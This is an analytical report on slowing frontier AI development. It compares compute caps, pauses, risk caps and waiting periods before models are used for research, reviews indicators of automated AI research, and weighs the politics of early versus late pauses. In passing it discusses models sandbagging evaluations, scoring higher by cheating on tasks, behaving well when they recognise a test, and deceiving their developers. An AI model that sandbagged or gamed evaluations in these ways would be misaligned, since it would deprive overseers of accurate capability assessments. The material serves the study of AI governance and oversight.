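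By late 2026 the group was recommending limits on compute first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they would use to set up a more lasting agreement. In Gan's scenario, where the cap could not begin until the Automated Coder arrived, it would delay the end of takeoff by only about seven months. Starting the cap earlier gains more time, but some of that time comes before takeoff.

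### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder version of the older-model rule in November 2026. One of his five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which he defines as AI models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

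The wait adds less time than one might expect, because research continues with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect with the AI Futures Project's simulation, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by about three and a half to five months. Roughly half of the delay to top-expert-dominating AI therefore comes after AI can do all AI research. The ranges around these medians are wide, and the estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much research speeds up as models improve.

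Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation to estimate how long the proposed wait would delay superintelligence. They point out that Amodei wrote in his previous essay of gaining "an extra year or two", which is several times that delay.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Gould and Bostock, this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels. Even if all capability research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

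Anthropic is delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues. In Lifland's simulation, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

A waiting period works well for adding time late in takeoff, but two or three months is too short to add much. A nine-month wait delays the end of takeoff by 7.6 months in Gan's scenario, and Lifland also recommends waiting longer than two or three months.

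### How the rules compare when safety research works differently

Gan compares the rules in the original scenario and nine variations on it. He adjusts each rule to cause a maximum delay of one year and starts each pause at its best date. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every scenario. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that risk, so a minus sign means the rule raises it.

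| Assumption about safety research or danger | Fixed shares | Pause, research compute moved to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Risk cap | Older-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 59 | 55 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Yield a quarter as high | 15 | 21 | 6 | −24 | −12 |
| Yield half as high | 35 | 35 | 8 | −21 | −6 |
| Yield 1.5 times as high | 68 | 66 | 17 | 60 | 20 |
| Yield triples during takeoff | 63 | 55 | 13 | 65 | 19 |
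| Half of knowledge goes out of date | 47 | 42 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Part of safety research speeds up with total compute | 71 | 68 | 17 | 74 | 36 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 59 | 49 | 12 | −24 | 7 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | 60 | 54 | 11 | 20 | 12 |
| State hazard continues after takeoff | 64 | 56 | 12 | 52 | 30 |

Fixed shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The two rules that add more time late can either raise or lower the risk. The risk cap's effect ranges from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74, and the older-model rule's effect ranges from raising it by 12 points to lowering it by 36.

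Timing is only part of the explanation, because fixed shares and the first kind of pause also move a lot of compute into safety research early. A pause that sends all compute to customers also adds its delay at a single level, but it lowers the risk by only 6 to 17 points.

Much of the benefit of fixed shares requires no delay. If a developer takes the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research alone, the risk in the original scenario falls by 29 points, half as much as with fixed shares. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) limits how much service customers may lose. Under that limit, spending most of the safety compute early lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one point more. A government that can't slow its companies could still lower the risk a good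 deal by requiring more safety research.

### Why late delay is less reliable

A late delay is worthwhile only if safety research is productive enough to outweigh the danger of the models in use. Waiting while the model is still weak does little harm, even if the research turns out to be poor.

Weak safety research does more harm under a risk cap than under fixed shares. Suppose a government sets the cap at 0.049 a month and research proves only a quarter as productive as expected. The developer has to slow down much more to stay below the cap, so some capability levels arrive 52 months late instead of 12. The monthly hazard is lower but lasts for many more months, and the risk of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. Fixed shares still cause a delay of exactly 12 months and lower the risk by 15 points.

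The risk cap does best under the assumptions that the AI Futures Project favours. It beats fixed shares by only two or three points if the yield triples during takeoff, or if part of safety research speeds up as compute grows. But it does worse than fixed shares by 40 points when the yield is a quarter of Gan's value, and by 56 points when the yield is half. Fixed shares are therefore the better choice for someone who is unsure how productive safety research will be.

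These comparisons depend on keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. To keep it there when safety research is less productive, Gan has to assume that the models themselves are less dangerous. If their danger stays the same, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The 0.049 cap lowers that to 88.1 percent, but it causes a delay of almost 33 months, far longer than the lead allows.

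Gan's risk cap also assumes that the developer goes at full speed until its hazard reaches the limit, and only then slows down and moves research compute to safety. A developer that prepared earlier could do much better under the same limit.

### When a pause can satisfy a risk cap

A pause can greatly lower total risk and still break a monthly cap on risk, because a low total can include a few very dangerous months. Gan checks whether the hazard stays within the cap before the pause, while the developer waits, and after the pause, when the new safety knowledge must keep it there until takeoff ends.

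The following results are for a twelve-month pause during which research compute moves to safety. They assume that the yield triples during takeoff and that half of early knowledge goes out of date. Under these assumptions, the best time to start the pause without a cap is month 9.2. After the pause, the developer follows its original path, with the usual 5 percent of compute for safety.

| Cap on monthly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in a month at the cap | Start dates that comply | Best start that complies | Fall in risk from 75% (points) |
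|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 4.8% | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | 14% | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 43 |
| 0.30 | 26% | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 48 |
| 0.50 | 39% | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 48 |

At 0.15 a month, a pause that starts before month 13.5 fails at the end of takeoff, because research yields little that early and too much of the knowledge is out of date by the time the final models arrive. A pause that starts after month 15.8 is too late because the developer has already broken the cap. The cap therefore makes the developer wait more than four months past the best date, and the pause lowers the risk by 43 points instead of 48.

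If the limit is 0.049, no start date for the pause works. The lead allows a pause of only 12 months, but an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep the final models below the limit. It would have to last 17.2 months even if the yield stayed constant and the knowledge lasted.

Only the first of these caps is realistic. Divided among three companies, 0.049 is about 1.6 percent a month each, already somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent. The other caps would allow at least a 14 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

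### Learning first, then repeating the original path

A developer can keep the 0.049 cap if it does far more safety research during the pause and afterwards. Under this plan, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the developer does only safety research at the Automated Coder stage. It then repeats its full-speed path at the original pace with a fraction of its compute, which leaves the rest for safety or customers.

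Whether the plan works depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's fitted yield, and the developer needs at least 17.2 months of research. The takeoff and the year of delay together last 30 months. If research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the one-year limit on delay.

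Learning first needs a little more than this minimum because the developer has to use some compute to build stronger models, and the cap must also cover the step hazard of training them. The table compares three versions of the plan.

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps the cap (Gan's fitted value = 1) | Service lost by customers over five years | Risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
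| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 5% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 4% | 8% |

The first version has the same cap and the same year of delay as the developer that slows down only when it reaches the cap, but its risk is 2 percent rather than 64.5 percent. The cap alone guarantees little, since a hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the protection comes from doing the research before the cap forces a slowdown.

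Of the versions that keep the cap when research productivity equals the fitted value, the last reduces customers' service the least, but it has no margin for error. A government that has to allow for weaker research would need something closer to the first version, even though customers would lose more service. The five-year losses look small because most of the total service comes in the later years, when there is far more compute and the models are better. Over two years, customers lose about half of their service even under the plans with smaller losses.

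Learning first also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it goes out of date during takeoff, even the first version would exceed the scenario's cap, because staying within it would require research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. A government that expects much of its early knowledge to go out of date would have to accept a looser cap or a longer delay.

### What each rule requires auditors to check

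A complete pause is the easiest rule to check, because auditors only need to confirm that companies are using all their compute to serve customers. Companies could still prepare for the restart by generating training data, and their staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

Under fixed shares, auditors must also tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the work they count as safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of it and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might leave their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a 5 percent minimum, allowing some exceptions to publication, and moving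 to 25 percent once the system works.

The older-model rule needs compute accounts because a company could break it by running its newest model on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips needs verified reports of how companies use their compute. Auditors would also have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research.

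The older-model rule works best if AI causes most of the speed-up in research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), because the company would also have given its more productive researchers more compute. If Tadepalli is right, a rule that limits only the models used for research does not slow more than half of the acceleration, which favours limits on compute.

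A risk cap is the hardest rule to apply, because assessors must estimate the hazard itself. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Lifland now opposes making risk caps the main way to slow AI at present.

Governments could also combine compute caps with older-model rules. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the two about equally, with a slight preference for compute caps. Politics aside, it favors using both, because a compute cap slows progress immediately and an older-model rule has more of its effect later.

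## Recognising that automated AI research is close

A government that plans to pause at the Automated Coder has to notice when it arrives. The AI Futures Project's test for that milestone is hypothetical, since no company will take AI away from all its programmers to run it. Auditors would have to infer the milestone's arrival from the length of tasks AI completes, benchmark scores and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. These indicators all show fast progress, but the dates they imply can differ by more than a year, which is a long time compared with an 18-month takeoff.

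### The length of tasks AI completes

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to how long people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an employee's daily work. The experts start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and most real work is less clearly specified.

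By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It published results from a larger set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field is also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

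METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months in either direction.

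How cheating is scored can matter far more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That gap equals more than 16 months of progress at the current rate. Because METR publishes its task topics, developers can also raise their scores by training on similar tasks, perhaps by accident. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of the original tasks.

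Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to extrapolate to the Automated Coder, and nobody knows which horizon to use as the endpoint. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone.

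In its November tests, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is better evidence that AI is far from automating all research than that it is far from the Automated Coder, which only has to automate software engineering.

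### Benchmarks and capability indices

Single benchmarks give little warning because scores can jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard setup. Progress was also surprising on tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon on these tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, whereas the research team had predicted 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

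A capability index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project put at 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, so a government would still have to decide which score should trigger a pause.

Indices also differ on whether progress has sped up. In August, Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, faster trend but Epoch AI's showed no recent change, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible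 explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### How much AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Project now prefers to track *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated in August that coding uplift was 2 and would reach about 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone in about May 2028.

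The present uplift is also a matter of judgment. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an April survey, though employees may exaggerate. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the milestone to about May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027, a difference of about 20 months.

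The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

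This doubling differs from a coding uplift of 2, because faster coding speeds up only part of research, and more computing power or staff can also speed up progress without help from AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

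### Whether a developer has crossed its own threshold

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that are supposed to prompt stronger precautions. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. Its public risk report of August 2026 estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version.

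METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold, and it could not settle the question even with unusually good access. If a threshold applies only once a company's central estimate reaches it, the company has a reason to choose the lower of two reasonable estimates. A rule that applied as soon as crossing the threshold became plausible would give companies less room to do this, but would cause more false alarms.

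Company leaders describe the trend more strongly than the August report did. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. According to IFP, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

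### Unreleased models and deliberate underperformance

Public tests of AI models lag behind companies' internal use of them. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026 and released it six weeks later. METR added a time horizon for an early version to its public page on May 8, more than ten weeks after internal use began.

A ten-week lag in public results hardly matters at the start of Gan's takeoff, when capability rises slowly, but it matters a great deal near the end. When a public result appeared for a model halfway up the capability scale, the developer's best model would already be about 85 percent of the way up.

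A company might also make its models score badly to avoid stricter rules. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could train the models further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and use AI to search the company's research for attempts to teach the models to underperform. Keeping some benchmarks private would make scores harder to manipulate.

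A misaligned model could underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to. Auditors who searched the company's research might then find nothing, so they would depend more on the extra training. They would also need access to the model before the company relied on it for research.

### Forecasts of the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and they have moved considerably within a year. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

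For the August update, the group extrapolated time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue separately, and got similar dates from all three. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of rapid AI progress. If reality continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028. Another of the forecasters gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. With a one in five chance that the milestone is still absent in 2035, a pause scheduled for a fixed date could easily miss takeoff altogether. (All these forecasts assume that developers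 go as fast as is technically feasible.)

### What mistiming a pause costs

Suppose a government can order one twelve-month pause during takeoff, with research compute moved to safety. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for different start dates under two sets of Gan's assumptions, compared with 75 percent without a pause. Most entries apply Gan's equations to dates that Gan doesn't report.

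| Start of pause | Constant yield, full transfer | Yield triples, half of knowledge goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% | 30% |
| Month 9 | 23% | 27% |
| Month 12 | 31% | 29% |
| Month 15 | 50% | 40% |
| Month 16 | 63% | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, the best time to start a pause is about month 9. Starting nine months too early is only 3 percentage points worse. Starting seven months too late is 23 points worse, and waiting another month adds 17 points to that loss. With a constant yield, a pause that starts after month 16.7 adds risk.

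Being late is so costly because half of the capability gain comes in the last three months.

Uncertainty about the date is a reason to aim early, because the same error is much more harmful when the target is late. Suppose the indicators are equally likely to be four months early or four months late. Under the right-hand column's assumptions, a government that aims for month 9 starts at month 5 or 13, and the average risk is 29 percent. If it aims for month 13, it starts at month 9 or 17, and the average risk is 47 percent.

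This asymmetry applies only within takeoff. An alarm a year or two before the Automated Coder could lead people to use up the available delay when a month of delay is worth much less. A false alarm could also make people less willing to accept a second pause. The indicators are therefore most useful for helping people avoid both using up the whole year of delay long before takeoff and waiting for proof until takeoff is nearly over.

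### Letting test results decide how long to wait

Bostrom models a pause whose length depends on safety tests. In the model, an AGI exists, but nobody knows how dangerous it would be to launch. The initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research lowers the risk as in his earlier model, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment.

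The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. After two passes the estimate is 13 percent, whereas research without tests would have lowered it only to 32 percent. At Bostrom's assumed rates, the first test comes after about two months and the second after about seven.

Bostrom's best policy is then to choose the launch date in response to test results instead of fixing it in advance. Decision-makers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In most of his cases, the expected delay is short but greater than zero, because the early months bring both fast safety progress and new information.

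In this model, a single test can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The model also assumes that a test's result depends only on how dangerous the system is, so it leaves out systems that behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. As Bostrom points out, testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

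Waiting for results is also more dangerous in Gan's scenario than in Bostrom's. Holding the model that exists at month 15 for seven months would add about 0.27 to cumulative hazard, even if safety research continued at its usual rate. Repeated testing is therefore better suited to early takeoff, when holding a model for another test adds little risk.

### Changing the speed limit as evidence arrives

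Testing helps a government decide when to let developers resume after a pause. Before it knows whether a pause is necessary, the government also has to decide how fast developers may go. It may not know whether warning signs will build up gradually or appear only shortly before a disaster.

Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who show that an *adaptive speed limit*, which changes as people learn about a technology's dangers, gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about them. This means that if a regulator judges each rule by the kind of learning under which it performs worst, the adaptive limit has the best result. Another rule might do better if the regulator could predict how evidence would arrive.

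During takeoff, such a limit could tighten when auditors see a large rise in research speed and loosen when safety tests go well. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, halving the pace at a given date and capability level means cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 12.5 percent, and halving it again means cutting that share to about 3 percent. These steps are only illustrative, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's result doesn't supply the thresholds. Their result also concerns uncertainty about how dangerous the technology is, whereas Gan's main uncertainty is about how productive safety research will be.

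IFP proposes a simpler conditional policy. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move resources into serving customers, developing applications, or making AI and society safer. IFP thinks concrete thresholds might help people who disagree about the speed of takeoff to reach a compromise.

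### What companies would have to disclose

All these policies require information that mostly stays inside the companies. IFP recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in the automation of AI research. It also wants Congress to require incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage those risks.

Governments also need people who can interpret the information. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and wants it to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Without such guidelines, officials who received reports of faster progress would have no agreed way to judge whether it was dangerous.

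Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access to AI companies, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic has committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. Continuing access would let outsiders examine a model sooner after a company first uses it.

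Access doesn't guarantee public disclosure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate concern for a policy meant to slow dangerous progress, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where redactions had affected the evidence behind them.

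A government could reduce this conflict by receiving the sensitive evidence confidentially and publishing only what others need to check its decisions. For example, it could publish the estimated research speed-up, the range of uncertainty and the date when a model entered internal use, while keeping training methods secret. The range would be as important as the estimate, because reporting an estimated speed-up of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, would warn of a doubling much earlier than reporting only that research has not yet doubled in speed.

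## Political feasibility of early and late pauses

A pause can only improve safety if people agree to it. Before takeoff, a government that wants a pause has only weak evidence of danger to justify it. By the time the evidence is strong, companies and countries have much more to gain from continuing development.

### What waiting does to evidence and temptation

Early on, advocates of a pause have to argue mostly from forecasts, and a company can truthfully reply that its current models have never caused a catastrophe. During takeoff, researchers may be able to point to models that deceive their developers or attack targets nobody chose. AI may also have put many people out of work by then, which could turn voters against it.

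But developers also gain more by cheating on a late pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer working at full speed takes eleven months to cover the first quarter of the capability scale and one month to cover the last. So a developer that secretly ignores a pause for a month gains about eleven times as much capability near the end of takeoff as near the start.

Small secret projects also become a bigger problem later in takeoff. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with a hundredth of a leading developer's research compute would progress a tenth as fast. In a year it would get through only about a tenth of the first quarter of the scale, but it could finish the last quarter in ten months. This ignores growth in compute and assumes that the project already has the best current model, perhaps because somebody stole it. Secret projects are also easier to find early in takeoff, when they need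 many skilled researchers and large training runs.

Commercial incentives also make a late pause harder. AI that can do most human work is worth far more than today's models, so companies will lobby harder to keep selling and improving it. Stock market listings could add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

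### How much more likely a late pause has to be

Stronger evidence could make a late pause more likely, but the pause also has to be useful when it comes. The table below combines likelihood and usefulness. It uses Gan's risk estimates for a twelve-month pause with research compute moved to safety, and assumes for illustration that a government has a 20 percent chance of achieving such a pause at the Automated Coder stage. The "chance needed" is the chance of achieving a later pause at which it would lower risk by the same amount, on average, as trying to pause at the Automated Coder stage.

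| Start of pause | Fall in risk, constant yield and full transfer (points) | Chance needed | Fall in risk, yield triples and half of knowledge goes out of date (points) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 60 | 20% | 45 | 20% |
| Month 9 | 52 | 23% | 48 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 44 | 27% | 46 | 20% |
| Month 15 | 25 | 48% | 35 | 26% |
| Month 16 | 12 | 100% | 25 | 36% |

For most of the first year of takeoff, the political chance of securing a pause matters more than differences in its safety value. If a few months of extra evidence raised that chance from 20 to 30 percent, waiting until month 12 would be worthwhile under either set of assumptions. By month 16, even a guaranteed pause might only be as valuable as a 20 percent chance of one at the start.

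A pause before takeoff, however, would reduce risk less than the same pause at the Automated Coder. In the earlier illustration, a month of safety research before takeoff leaves an eighth as much useful knowledge as a month at the Automated Coder. A year's pause with the usual safety share would then lower the risk from 75 to about 70 percent, compared with 40 percent at the Automated Coder. For a government that could have only one of the two, the early pause would be the better choice only if it were about eight times as likely to succeed, or about two and a half times as likely under more optimistic guesses about early research.

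### The case for pausing as soon as possible

People who want an immediate pause can accept that today's models aren't very dangerous. They argue that stopping will only get harder. They also distrust any plan to restrain AI only after it has transformed the economy, because nobody can predict which institutions will still work by then.

Some critics of waiting also worry that AI might become able to cause a catastrophe before it is much help with safety research. Defenders of waiting reply that models' coding and mathematics have improved faster than their deception and sabotage have worsened, so this would take a sudden jump. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has established how misalignment changes with capability, and the tests for it are poor. We can infer little from the safety of current models about the safety of a model that could double the speed of the hardest alignment research.

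The value of an immediate pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. On the illustrative figures, an immediate pause would need to last eight years to produce as much useful safety knowledge as a one-year pause at the Automated Coder stage. Many advocates would accept eight years, since they want the pause to continue until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. A pause that long would be much better than a one-year early pause if it held, but it would also be much harder to sustain, partly because any cap on training compute would have to keep tightening as algorithms improved.

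### The case for committing now to pause later

A conditional pause starts when AI reaches a danger threshold that a government or company has chosen in advance, and ends when developers can show they have dealt with the danger. In one example from 2023, developers would stop once tests showed that a model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

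A rule against companies building systems that fail an agreed test is easier to adopt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Even people who expect AI to be safe can accept it. Any pause it triggers would also come when researchers have better models to study, and it might last longer because more people would by then believe in the danger.

A conditional promise to pause is unreliable because a company can agree while the threshold is far away and it has to give up little, then dispute the test when stopping would cost billions. Even when outsiders had good access, people disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An unconditional ban is cruder, but developers have fewer ways to get around it.

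A conditional pause also requires preparation, since governments can't negotiate a treaty in the last few months of takeoff. Nuclear arms control talks between two countries have typically taken years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty. In the running example, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029, so even three-year talks would have had to start by January 2026.

### The case for building the capacity first

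A third position is that governments should prepare to slow AI without deciding yet whether to do so. They would set up ways to monitor compute, hire people who can judge the evidence and give officials the legal power to act. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, takes this position. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools, but not to slow AI yet.

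Preparation can be valuable even if it causes no delay by itself. Suppose it raises the chance of a year's pause at the Automated Coder from 20 to 30 percent, and that such a pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The average risk then falls by 3.5 percentage points. That is about three quarters of the reduction from a year's pause well before takeoff in the illustration, and it uses up none of the lead.

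The weakness of preparation alone is that somebody still has to decide to use the tools. If no rule says when, leaders have to decide at the moment when they have most to lose by stopping. Preparation and a conditional commitment therefore work better together. The commitment means that whoever wants to continue has to make the case for it, and the tools let a government check that everybody has stopped.

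### How one pause affects the next

An early pause could make a later one easier. Companies would learn how to shut down research safely, auditors would find out what they can't see, and governments could no longer say that stopping is impossible. But Bostrom writes that a pause could also backfire if it comes too early, looks pointless and discredits later calls to stop.

The illustrative figures show how large this effect would have to be. If a government has an even chance of achieving a year's pause at the Automated Coder, the average risk is 57.5 percent. The table shows what happens if it also pauses for a year well before takeoff and developers then return to their old pace.

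| Effect of the early pause on the later one | Chance of the later pause | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Practice makes it easier | 60% | 50% |
| No effect | 50% | 53% |
| Disappointment makes it harder | 30% | 60% |

The early pause lowers the average risk as long as the chance of the later pause stays above about 38 percent. So a moderate loss of credibility would cancel out the benefit of the early pause.

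A pause can lose credibility even when it works, because people can't see the disaster it prevented. Amodei took a similar risk in September 2026 when he said he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, critics may call his warning a false alarm, even if better safeguards were the reason.

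A conditional pause is partly protected against this, because its supporters can point to the test result that triggered it. If the pause ends when developers meet a stated safety requirement, people can also judge it by that requirement, and not only by whether a catastrophe occurred.

### How people understood the employees' statement

The July statement was evidence that many people inside the companies took the danger of rapid automated research seriously. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. In September he went further and said AI companies might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

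Signing required little sacrifice from the employees, though. Their support also doesn't translate directly into restraint because, according to the statement itself, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

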